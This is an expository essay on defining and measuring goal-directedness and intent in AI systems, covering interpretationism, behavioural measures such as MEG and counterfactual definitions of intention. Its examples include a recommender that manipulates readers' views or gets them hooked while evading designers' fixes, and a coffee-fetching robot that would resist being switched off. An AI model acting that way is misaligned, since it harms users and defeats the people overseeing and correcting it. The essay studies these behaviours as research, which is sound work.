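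They may still lead researchers to look for different things. The critic's example was AlphaGo, whose learned network for evaluating positions plays very well even without search. It would be hard to tell the network alone from the full system by watching them play, but knowing which one we have is very useful for predicting its moves in positions we have never seen it face. The researcher could welcome the example for that reason.

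Later the researcher called some of the earlier writing confused and denied wanting to abandon talk of beliefs and desires. The revised, more modest claim was that when we worry about goal-directed systems, we are worrying about a range of behaviours, such as resisting correction, that we need to understand better. Even someone who defines goals by internal structure needs this understanding, since a structural definition also constrains how the system behaves. The researcher thought the main dispute was over whether anyone could specify that range, and said that if it proved impossible, people should try something else.

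A similar argument took place in the comments on the 2019 paper by Hubinger and his colleagues. One reader doubted that it was important to distinguish a mesa-objective, which the system uses in its own search, from a behavioural objective, which it merely appears to pursue. A tree behaves as if it were maximising the sunlight on its leaves, and that description is useful whether or not anything in the tree is searching. The reader added that a mesa-objective might be a poor guide to behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, because the system's model of the world might fail there.

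A co-author replied that describing almost any system as an agent will go wrong somewhere, and that knowing about an internal evaluation helps us see where. The description is likely to fail wherever the evaluation doesn't connect to the rest of the system as it should. If we know only that a system has looked as if it were pursuing X, we don't know why the description has worked so far, so we can't easily tell when it will stop working. For System B, for instance, "it wants predictable users" may work for years and then fail when the site adds video. This is a strong reason to look inside, but the reason is that doing so improves prediction, so someone who holds the interpretive view can accept it.

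A commenter proposed redefining a mesa-optimiser as any network that we interpret as having goals, whether or not it searches. The paper's main concern would still apply, since we could still train a system for one goal and get a system with another. Someone objected that there is more to goals than interpretation, because we can study motivation in the brain and we experience our own motives directly. The commenter agreed, but thought it best to work abstractly until researchers knew more about how future systems would be built.

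### Language models

Philosophers usually call the interpretive view *interpretationism*. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, used it to address a puzzle about chatbots. A language model can make up a name for something new and go on using it. If the model were like a photocopier, its text would have meaning only because people wrote the text it learned from, but no person has used this name before. We could easily explain how the name gets its meaning if the model had beliefs, desires and intentions. According to interpretationism, the model has them if and only if supposing so explains its behaviour well, and no particular internal states are required. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism is not a claim about consciousness or intelligence, and that it might attribute beliefs and desires to very simple creatures too.

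It is hard to tell whether a model's behaviour is stable enough for an interpretationist to attribute goals to it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation, but they find the evidence about dispositions to act inconclusive. For an interpretationist, the second finding matters more. If a chatbot recommends caution when we phrase a question one way and boldness when we phrase it another way, we can't predict much by saying that it wants people to be cautious.

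Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman respond to this by saying we should stop looking for one set of beliefs and desires that belongs to the whole model. In a comment on pauldfr's Substack, Goldstein suggests that each conversation is roughly its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires. The same model might then seek approval in one conversation and not in another. If that is right, the question of whether the model as a whole is optimising for approval may not have a single answer. Its designers would do better to ask in which conversations it seeks approval, and how often.

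Goldstein and Lederman call their view *objective interpretationism*. They hold that the beliefs and desires it attributes to a system are real, not just "as if". Goldstein compares them to tectonic plates, which exist if and only if they belong to the best theory of geology, and belong to that theory if and only if they help to explain the geological data. In psychology the data are behaviour, so beliefs and desires exist if they are part of the best theory of behaviour, whether or not the system contains structured representations. The LessWrong post *tools agents and sycophantic things* also treats each conversation as a separate subject, but only for practical purposes, and stays mostly agnostic about whether language models have minds.

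The Substack questions whether the comparison works. We believe in plates because we infer that they are real things which cause earthquakes, and it would be odd to accept that explanation while staying neutral about the cause. Goldstein wants the same confidence about desires without committing himself to any particular cause inside the machine. An interpretationist might answer that we are quite confident about centres of gravity, even though they aren't physical objects. Still, it is fair to worry that the comparison lends the theory more support than it should, since the geological explanation depends on the plates being physically there.

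### A machine with every answer written down

Ned Block described the hardest case for this view in 1981. Imagine that a team of programmers writes down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour, and loads the list into a machine. When you type something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with exactly what you and it have typed so far, and prints the next line. It would talk about any subject as sensibly as a person would, but it only looks up its replies and does nothing like thinking. Block thought the machine was about as intelligent as a toaster, and that all the intelligence we would see in its replies belonged to its programmers.

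If Block is right, two systems can behave alike even though only one of them has thoughts, so having thoughts can't consist in behaving a certain way. The same argument applies to goals. The interpretive view implies that a lookup table of System A's choices wants predictable readers just as much as A does.

Dennett replies that nobody could build Block's machine, because the number of possible conversations grows too quickly. Any real chatbot that talks sensibly for an hour must therefore work in some cleverer way. This does not fully answer Block, who only needed the machine to be possible in principle, because a definition should give the right answer about imaginary cases as well as real ones.

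Dennett also rejects the intuition behind objections of this kind. He holds that having thoughts is nothing more than acting in every way like someone who has them, so a perfect behavioural double of a person could not lack thoughts. Many people will find it hard to believe that a list of sentences could have thoughts.

A milder reply, which fits optimisation better than it fits thought, is that the machine's behaviour makes sense because of the hard work its programmers must have done to decide which conversations were sensible. The reader who brought up the tree made the same point on Dennett's behalf, arguing that we are right to treat the tree as an agent whether it does the computing or evolution did it beforehand. The reader made exceptions for consciousness and for some kinds of self-reflection, which a system may not be able to prepare in advance.

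Learning that the system was a lookup table would not reassure the people reading the news, because a table that covered every input would get round the designers' fixes exactly as System A does. Calling it an optimiser correctly warns people about how it would behave. But calling it *deliberate* sounds wrong, because the deliberating happened elsewhere, when someone filled in the table. So Block's machine is a stronger objection to the interpretive view as an account of deliberation than as an account of which systems to fear.

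### Thermostats and trees

Other critics object that the view attributes goals to too many things. If a tree counts as wanting sunlight and a thermostat as wanting the room at 65 degrees, then having a goal is not distinctive, and it hardly seems worrying that a recommender has one.

Dennett's answer begins with cases where the intentional stance explains nothing. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that it is in the best possible place, but this tells us nothing we didn't already know. Describing a thermostat in this way tells us very little more. Dennett points out that the same device, connected differently, could control the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train, so it is rather generous to say that its beliefs are about the room. Suppose we give it more ways to find out how warm the room is and more ways to act, so that it can see whether people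 are shivering, order fuel when the supply is low, and light a fire if the boiler fails. The more we add, the fewer other jobs the same device could do unchanged, and the more natural it is to say that it is concerned with the temperature of this room. Dennett sees no particular point at which it starts to have real beliefs.

On this account, optimising for something is a matter of degree. System B counts as optimising more than the thermostat does, and the difference grows with the number of reflexes it has. But it counts as optimising less than System A, which keeps behaving as if it wants predictable readers even after its designers block its usual methods.

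Allowing for degrees of optimising does not fully remove the objection. Most people who ask whether a recommender is deliberately changing their views want a yes or a no, but under the interpretive view the answer is a matter of degree. Someone who holds this view can set a threshold, but the theory doesn't include one, so they will have to choose it by asking how much goal-like behaviour is dangerous.

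### What is left for tools to find

People often hope for more from transparency tools than this view allows. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, suggests that studying an AI system's internal mechanisms might help us to know its goals and plans. Dennett would agree that it might help, but in "True Believers" he says that we first find that the intentional stance works on a thing and then try to interpret some of its internal states as representations, rather than finding representations inside it and then crediting it with beliefs. A state is a representation because of the part it plays in regulating behaviour.

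One common-sense way to identify an internal state as a belief, a desire or an intention is to check which of the three roles it plays. The 2026 draft *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that the tools for doing this are too fragile to rely on so heavily, and that interpretability research should be grounded in behaviour.

Dennett holds that being an agent consists in having a pattern of behaviour that intentional explanations capture. List also uses the success of these explanations to identify agents, but he treats it as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. He compares this with gravity, which we believe in because it explains so much, without supposing that it consists in our explanations. On List's view, whether a system is an agent is a fact beyond the pattern in its behaviour, and looking inside the system might in principle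 give us further evidence about it.

Suppose the news site's engineers have a year of logs that fit two descriptions equally well, one that the recommender wants clicks and the other that it wants predictable readers. The descriptions differ on what it would do with a reader who clicked more when her views were unsettled, but the logs contain no such reader. An activation intervention might show the engineers what the system would do with her. If it does, Dennett agrees that they have discovered something, because the two descriptions make different predictions and the engineers now know which to trust.

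Now suppose the two descriptions agree about everything the system would do, for every possible reader, and neither is simpler. In "Real Patterns", Dennett allows that two people might see different patterns in the same data, each with its own exceptions, and both be right. Here he would say there is no deeper fact about what the recommender wants, so even a perfect tool could not find one. A mechanist would expect the tool to show which quantity the system scores.

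The mechanist's extra fact may matter to the engineers, whatever they call it. A policy covers everything the system would do as it now stands, but not what it would do if someone altered it. Two recommenders with the same policy could respond differently to retraining if one had a separate score and the other had only reflexes. On the interpretive view, this difference is about how the systems would change, not what they want. The engineers would still need a transparency tool to detect it before retraining.

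## Measuring optimisation by how well a goal predicts behaviour

On the interpretive view, whether System B wants predictable users depends on how well that description predicts what it shows them. Dennett left this test informal, so two engineers who disagree about the recommender could each claim that their own description was more useful. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do, but it treats a measurable definition of goals and beliefs as future work. Several groups of researchers have nevertheless proposed ways to measure how well a goal explains behaviour.

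### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from the idea that we can describe anything with inputs and outputs in two ways. A *device* description is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, such as "turn right when there is a wall ahead". An *agent* description names a goal and predicts the actions that would best achieve it. They ask which description an observer should find more probable after watching the system, not which one is true of it.

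For a falling stone, the device description is better, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. There is a strong case for the agent description of AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without any search. A device description would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

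To compare the descriptions, the observer draws up a list of possible devices and a list of possible agents, and gives each list half of the prior probability. The observer then works out how probable the system's actions were according to each list, averaging over everything on it. If we call the results *D* for devices and *G* for agents, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent as

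*G* / (*G* + *D*).

In a small invented example, a robot makes ten moves on a grid, each in one of four directions. We consider 16 possible goals, all equally likely, and assume that an agent makes the best move for its goal 90 per cent of the time. All ten moves are the best ones for one goal, and the other 15 fit so badly that we can ignore them. The agent list then gives these moves a probability of 0.9¹⁰/16, or about 0.022. If the only device on our list moves at random, the device list gives them a probability of 0.25¹⁰, which is less than one in a million. The odds are about 23,000 to 1 in favour of an agent.

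But suppose that all ten moves were to the right, and that we also consider a device that always goes right, apart from the same 10 per cent of slips. If this device has a quarter of the prior probability of all devices, it gives the moves a probability of 0.9¹⁰/4, or about 0.087, and the odds are now 4 to 1 in favour of a device. The robot may have made exactly the same moves in both calculations, and the conclusion changed because we added another device to the list.

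A winding path is better evidence of a goal. For any series of turns, there is some device that would produce it, but there are so many such devices that each can have only a small share of the prior probability. If the device that fits the path has a thousandth of that probability, the agent is again the more probable explanation, by about 60 to 1.

Orseau and his co-authors tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agents they considered each had the goal of reaching one of the balloons, and made mistakes at an unknown rate. The devices could react only to their last move and to whatever was in front of them, which still allowed about 10¹⁴ different rules. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. They also favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon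 instead of the 36 it needed, because the balloon was hard to reach even by a poor route. When the triangle ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, the odds strongly favoured a device. A very simple rule predicts the turns at the walls, though someone watching might well say that the triangle wanted to avoid them.

The result also depends on which agents are on the list. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then changed course and went to the green one. A device explained this path better when the list contained only agents with a fixed goal, but an agent explained it far better once the list included agents that occasionally switched goals.

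One proposal avoids choosing the devices by hand by including every possible computer program and giving shorter programs a higher prior probability. But some of those programs can work out what an agent would do, so the device description of an agent never has to be much longer than the agent description. The paper therefore considers penalising programs that take a long time to run. Agent descriptions aren't penalised for the time their planning takes, however, so everything may then look like an agent. The paper suggests lowering the prior probability of agents to compensate, which is reasonable, but we can't tell from the system's behaviour how much to lower it.

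The method also departs from Dennett's idea when we watch a system for a long time. Suppose a transparency tool gives the engineers System B's complete list of reflexes, which takes 10,000 bits to write down and predicts every choice perfectly. "It wants predictable users" takes only a few bits but is right 90 per cent of the time. If B always chooses among four articles, and its exceptions are spread evenly over the other three, the list saves about 0.63 bits per choice. After about 16,000 choices, which a busy news site makes very quickly, the total saving exceeds the list's extra length, and Bayes' rule favours the device from then on. Yet the short description is still as useful as before. So the probability that something is an agent, in this sense, isn't quite the same as the usefulness of treating it as one.

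### Doing better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses random guessing as its baseline instead of a list of devices. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is roughly how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random.

A goal alone doesn't tell us how a clumsy system would pursue it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that a system could have on average, and for each level they take the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its competence. When there is a single decision, the resulting policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility). If β is zero, the policy is completely random. As β increases, the policy chooses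 the best action more and more reliably. The measure uses whichever of these policies best predicts the system:

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( ln π′(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

In this formula, π is the system's actual policy, and π′ can be any of the policies derived from the goal. The system observes *s* and chooses *d* from *n* options. We add up the terms over all its decisions, and E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π. The first logarithm is higher when the goal predicts the choice well, and the second is the value we would get by guessing.

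MacDermott and colleagues' main example is a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and moves one way or the other. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time, so does the best-fitting policy, and the average logarithm of that policy's predictions is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or about −0.325. Guessing gives ln ½, or about −0.693. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.368 nats (a nat is a unit of information, like a bit, but based on natural logarithms). MacDermott and colleagues use a mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, which scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores zero.

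We can read these scores as amounts of evidence. Ten independent choices by the 90 per cent mouse would give 3.68 nats on average, which corresponds to odds of about 40 to 1 against its choices being random.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. The score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's success or failure was an accident, and consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. So a recommender that carefully kept its readers' views from becoming predictable could score as highly as System A. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give negative scores to systems that do worse than chance, which anyone worried about manipulation would want to do.

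The measure can also be used without knowing exactly what the goal is. The paper gives the example of a content recommender that we suspect of influencing users' preferences, though we don't know in which direction. We can choose a target, such as users' views, and take the highest score among all utility functions that depend on it.

They tested both versions of the measure in CliffWorld, a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes blows it off course. With one goal square, the best policy scored 37.8 for the true reward. With four goal squares, the score fell to 18.9, because more policies do well when the task is easier, so success is weaker evidence of trying. But the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed between about 32 and 35 however many goal squares there were. The agent always headed for the nearest ones, so a narrower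 goal predicted its moves better than the real one.

One of these results also shows that the calculation is hard. With a single goal square, the search for the best-fitting utility function found one that scored only 34.3, although the true reward scored 37.8. The paper warns that the search can miss the best function, so it gives only a lower bound on the best score.

### What a high score can hide

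Suppose System C pursues clicks from users given the views they already hold. If the articles that get the most clicks also make people's views more predictable, the hypothesis that C wants predictable users will predict its choices quite well, and C may get a high score for a goal that plays no part in why it acts. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this problem. Their measure depends on the situations the system actually meets, where a false goal can score well because it is correlated with the true one. They suggest that changing the system's circumstances might separate the two goals, but leave this for later work.

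A similar difficulty arises when one outcome is a means to another. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions can affect *T* only by affecting *S*, then the system scores at least as highly for *S* as for *T*. An agent with a goal for next week must therefore also appear to have a goal for tomorrow, so we can find evidence of a goal without looking far into the future. But suppose a recommender can affect next year's clicks only by changing people's views. If it is optimising for those clicks, it will score at least as highly for people's views, and we can't tell from that score whether it aims to influence views for their own sake. This may not matter to designers who want to protect people's views, since a recommender that changes views to get clicks also threatens those views.

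The score can also be misleadingly low if the engineers choose the wrong target. If they measure only a recommender's effects on political views, the score may be low even if the recommender is strongly optimising to change what people buy. If they instead choose the system's own outputs as the target, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score, because one possible "goal" is to produce exactly those outputs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it wouldn't be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

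A more immediate obstacle for the news site's engineers is that they can't calculate the score without running different policies in the same environment and measuring the results. A year of logs from one recommender isn't enough. They would have to try other recommenders on real readers or simulate the readers.

### Allowing for ability

A mouse with a blocked nose may want cheese very much and still go the wrong way half the time, and MEG would give it a score of zero. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, describe this as a general weakness of behavioural measures, because consistent failure may show that a system lacks the ability rather than the goal.

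*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) tries to correct for this. It defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has. The researchers test those abilities on smaller tasks, estimate how well a model with those abilities could do on a larger task that combines them, and compare that estimate with how well the model actually does.

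Some invented numbers show why the correction matters. Suppose 20 out of 100 readers would become predictable whatever a recommender did. Recommender X forecasts well and could raise the number to 60, but raises it only to 30. Recommender Y forecasts poorly and could raise it only to 32, but gets to 31. They cause about the same amount of drift, but X achieves a quarter of the increase it is capable of, while Y achieves more than nine-tenths. If we judged them by results alone, we would miss that Y is optimising much harder for predictable readers, and that better forecasts would make it much more dangerous.

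In early 2025, Everitt and his co-authors tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed. That result may not hold for newer models. The more lasting finding, as Arghal and colleagues summarise it, is that goal-directedness differs measurably from performance and carries over from one task to another.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of ability. If a model makes little effort on the smaller tasks, we will underestimate what it can do, and it will seem more committed to the larger task than it is.

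Arghal and colleagues study the problem in a simpler setting by asking gpt-oss-20b, an openly available language model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square in a grid. The model made more mistakes in larger grids and grids with more walls, as we would expect if it were trying to reach the goal and sometimes failing. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal.

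They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. If we measured only how well the model pursued the goal square, we would attribute these moves to lack of ability. We would see a pattern in the mistakes if we also considered the key as a possible goal. So we still have to guess which goals to test for, even if we correct for ability.

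### A goal for every behaviour

So far, we have assumed that some goals fit a system better than others, and that some systems may have no goal that fits. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) find in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that without further restrictions we can attribute a goal to anything.

They imagine a theorist who knows a system's whole policy and wants to describe the system as a rational agent. The theorist invents a *teleo-environment*, an imaginary world together with an event that counts as success. The world represents the system's beliefs, and needn't resemble the real one, while the event represents its goal. If the system's policy would give it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that world, the theorist can consistently attribute those beliefs and that goal to the system.

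Every system can be described as optimising for some goal, though the description may be trivial. For example, if nothing a system does could affect its chance of success, every policy is equally good, so the system's own policy is among the best.

If we could find a world in which the system's policy is the only best one, we could work out everything the system does from a goal and beliefs. McGregor and his co-authors prove that such a world exists if and only if the system is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random. For a deterministic system, we can invent a world where it can no longer succeed once it departs from its actual behaviour. The policy of a system that sometimes chooses at random is a mixture of deterministic policies. If that mixture is among the best policies, the deterministic ones in it must be equally good, so the mixture can't be the only best one.

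The full proof is in the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which also describes an exception. If we compare a system only with others that have the same limitations, a random policy can be the only optimal one. In a simple version of a well-known puzzle, a driver has to leave a motorway by the second of two exits, but can't tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one. He will fail if he always takes the first exit he sees or never takes one. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he has a one in four chance of succeeding, the best he can do.

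The main result is that a suitable goal and set of beliefs would determine the behaviour of any deterministic system. It doesn't show that every such system has one true goal, because different combinations of goals and beliefs can generally produce the same behaviour. If System B is deterministic, we might be able to describe it as wanting predictable readers and having fairly accurate beliefs about them. But we can also describe it as wanting to avoid destruction and believing that an inspector will destroy it unless it shows each reader the article that it does in fact show. Both descriptions imply the same choices for every possible reader.

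Requiring a description to make sense over time won't rule out the one about the inspector. McGregor and colleagues show that if a goal and set of beliefs fit a system now, an updated version of them will also fit after the system's next action and observation. The rule for updating is close to Bayes' rule, except that the system must reason as if it had not yet succeeded. It only needs to succeed once, so if it already has, its next choice makes no difference. It should therefore plan for the case in which it hasn't.

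McGregor and colleagues call their theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and present it as a challenge to the approach of Orseau and his co-authors. If every deterministic system is the best possible agent for some purpose, we can't recognise agents by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for something. But Orseau and his co-authors also ask which description is more probable, and can give a complicated story about an inspector a very low prior probability. The theorem shows how much their method depends on those priors, but doesn't show that it fails. McGregor and colleagues themselves suspect that explaining a system in this way would rarely if ever be useful, and say that their framework crucially lacks a way to decide which descriptions are better.

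In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo narrow the choice by considering a system's internal states. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world.) They assign a belief to each internal state, then check whether the system moves between states as a rational agent with those beliefs would, and whether it chooses the best action given them. The inspector story would have to fit what happens inside System B as well as what B does. But the test requires us to know how the system works internally, and the assigned beliefs still don't have to be true.

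### Where the system ends

Before we can measure a system's goals, we have to decide what belongs to the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) says that whenever we call something an agent, we make this choice and three others: what makes it the source of its own actions, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. The paper calls these choices together a *reference frame* and argues that something is an agent only relative to one.

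A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees" perfectly. We need a principle to rule out goals like this, and different principles will rule out different goals. Similarly, a policy that always gives the same response to the same input may seem adaptive, because its outputs change with its inputs, or completely fixed, because the rule linking them never changes.

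Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and say it still needs a formal proof. They describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, which seems too strong, since they also suggest that we could choose the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power. Speed usually has to be measured relative to something too, but for a driver approaching a wall, the wall is the obvious choice.

Where we draw the boundary of a system can matter in practice. Suppose that the news site's designers retrain System B every night, using the same reward as before. The network alone can't replace a reflex that its designers have blocked, but the network and the nightly training together may well find a replacement within a few days. Either boundary is acceptable, but the wider one suits a designer who wants to know what will happen to the site's readers, while the narrower one suits someone who wants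 to know whether it is safe to copy the network to another site without the training.

### Missing cheese, particular cheese and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that we can't measure goal-directedness objectively. Most of their objections to behavioural measures are variations on the example of the mouse and its cheese.

In one variation, the maze contains no cheese. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, so even a mouse that wanders at random is behaving optimally. If we call something goal-directed whenever its behaviour is optimal for the goal, anything in this maze seems to be pursuing cheese, whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that their measure gives a score of zero whenever a system can't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this but point out that zero is then the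 highest score any mouse could get, so it doesn't show that the mouse isn't looking for cheese. They are right, but MacDermott and colleagues don't claim that it does. They treat the score as evidence, and say that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't necessarily mean that the goal is absent. To test whether the mouse is pursuing cheese, we need to observe it in a maze that contains some.

A harder objection is that we can describe a goal at many levels of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any piece, or just something to eat. It might want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it for later. We can keep adding conditions, and some of the resulting goals will fit everything the mouse has done. In CliffWorld, for example, "reach the nearest goal squares" fitted better than "reach any goal square".

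We can often separate two such goals by testing the mouse where they lead to different actions, for example by offering it bread. There will always be finer distinctions that we haven't tested, but we don't usually need to settle all of them. The news site's designers need to know whether the recommender is optimising for readers with predictable views or just for clicks, but they probably don't need to know whether its goal varies slightly by day of the week.

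Rajcic and Søgaard's last variation adds a second mouse. If the two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, which in turn depends on what the other expects. The causal diagrams that MacDermott and colleagues use can't contain such loops. Game-theoretic methods can handle them, but require strong assumptions about how the mice reason, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

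We can avoid this problem by treating the other mouse as part of the environment, as long as its behaviour doesn't depend on the policy we are testing. That may be reasonable for a single reader over a few days, but less so for rival news sites, which will change what they publish when they see what works. Goals are therefore hard to measure among competitors, but this doesn't show that competitors have none. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that lacking a measurement of something isn't evidence that it is absent.

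They infer from these cases that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. (They also reject attempts to find goals by probing a network's internal states, for partly different reasons.) Someone who holds the interpretive view could accept this, because on that view having a goal is fitting a certain kind of model. Once we fix the target, the possible goals and the situations, everyone who calculates correctly will get the same answer.

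The worry is more serious because reasonable choices sometimes give very different answers. When MacDermott and colleagues made an agent in CliffWorld act at random about a tenth of the time, it scored 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best-fitting utility function. This is probably because the measure is based on the assumption that a goal-directed agent avoids its worst mistakes, while random slips can take this agent over the cliff. We could reasonably say that the agent is barely pursuing the reward or that it is clearly pursuing something, but a single number for "how goal-directed it is" would be misleading.

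Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful in suitable settings if people state the assumptions behind them. They would rather put systems into realistic simulations with other agents and look for behaviour such as persistence, without trying to identify the goal. This could show the news site's designers whether a recommender would restore the lost drift after they pushed angry articles down the page. The designers would still have to build simulated readers, as they probably would to calculate MEG, and either result would be only as reliable as the simulated readers were realistic.

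## The view that intent is shown by counterfactual tests

Engineers who have built simulated readers can also change how those readers respond to the news, so that each reader ends up with the same predictable views as before, whatever articles the recommender shows. If the recommender was showing angry articles to make readers predictable, it no longer has a reason to show them, but if it had some other reason, it should continue.

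The counterfactual view relies on tests of this kind. It doesn't require the agent to represent an objective internally, but it does require more than a goal that predicts what the agent does, because a side effect can be just as predictable as the outcome the agent wants.

### Building the definition

Ward and colleagues start with a simple version and refine it twice. In the simple version, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if a different action would become just as good for the agent once it, too, was guaranteed to cause that outcome.

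The main example is Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. He knows the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he could get the insurance money without a fire, he would no longer want to start one, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

The test also identifies intended means to an end. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, work the espresso machine, and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. It would skip getting the beans if it already had them, and it wouldn't resist if nobody could switch it off. So it intends to get the beans and to stay switched on, though only for the sake of the coffee. AI safety researchers call these *instrumental goals*, and worry about them because resisting shutdown would help with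 almost any task.

The simple version of the test fails when an agent has several reasons for acting. Suppose Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. Each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs her 5, so she gains 7 by giving. If she could have one of the benefits without giving, keeping her money would be worth only 4. She would still give, so no single benefit passes the test. If she could have two of them without giving, keeping her money would be worth 8, so she would keep it, and the pair passes. Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that passes the test together and no smaller part of that set passes. Each of Alice's three benefits belongs to such a pair. The charity's newsletter, which she will also receive, belongs to no such set, because removing it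 from any set would not change whether the set passes.

The last refinement deals with luck. In one example, a spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into minefields. Sometimes a signal doesn't arrive and the submarine picks a direction at random. If it happens to pick the minefield, the spy gets what he wanted but hasn't intentionally caused it. The final definition therefore applies to an outcome in particular circumstances, and excludes those in which the outcome would have happened whatever the agent did.

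All these comparisons concern the world as the agent believes it to be. Ward and colleagues use an old philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. His nerves make him lose control of the car, and he runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle.

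Much of this comes from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also fix certain outcomes and ask whether the agent would then be as happy to do something else, and they show that the answer depends heavily on the alternative. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and will impress his girlfriend, instead of one that pays the same and would please his parents. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, but compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her, since he would have earned the money either way.

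### Comedy, drama and addictive material

Ward and colleagues apply the definition to a machine using a *structural causal influence model*, a diagram in which arrows show which variables affect which, together with a rule for how each variable depends on those with arrows into it. Only the *decision* has no rule, because the agent's policy determines it. The *utility* is what the agent tries to maximise. Once we have a policy, we can replace one of the other rules and work out what would happen.

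In one example, half the users like comedy and half like drama, and a recommender scores 1 if a user watches and 0 otherwise. The recommender can get the maximum score either by matching users' tastes or by showing everyone addictive material.

We can compare the recommender that shows everybody addictive material with one that shows everybody comedy. The comedy recommender scores only 0.5 on average, because the drama fans don't watch. If we guarantee that they watch anyway, it scores 1, the same as the addictive policy. So the addictive recommender intentionally causes the drama fans to watch. By this comparison, it doesn't intentionally cause the comedy fans to watch, since comedy would have kept them too. Comparing it with a recommender that shows everybody drama gives the opposite result.

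Ward and colleagues then suppose that some users fall asleep with the app running, which counts as watching. This is the best possible outcome for the recommender, but the recommender can't make anyone fall asleep. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, whether an agent intends to bring about an outcome depends on the best result it considers possible. According to Ward and colleagues, this implies that the recommender intends people to watch only when they are asleep. Their own definition avoids this implication, and they prove that under it an agent can intentionally cause only what its decision actually causes in its own model of the world.

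The example has no separate variable for addiction, but we can add one. Suppose addictive material gets people hooked, and hooked users watch whatever comes next. If we guarantee that everyone is hooked, showing comedy to everybody works as well as showing addictive material. The recommender that shows addictive material therefore intends to get people hooked, as a means of making them watch. The recommender that matches tastes has the same reward and options and does equally well, but it doesn't intend anything about whether people are hooked. It leaves them unhooked, but guaranteeing that wouldn't make any other policy more attractive.

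### Incentives and how to remove them

Designers often have to judge a system before they have trained it, when there is no policy to test. They can still ask whether the set-up gives an agent a reason to influence something. *Agent Incentives* (2021) defines an *instrumental control incentive* for this purpose. Roughly, an agent has such an incentive over *X* if, whichever optimal policy it follows, there is some action *a* for which

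E[*U* with *X* set as if the agent had done *a*] ≠ E[*U*].

Here *U* is the agent's total utility, E is the expected value of *U*, and everything else about the agent's action stays the same. In other words, being able to control *X* separately from the rest of what it does would matter to the agent.

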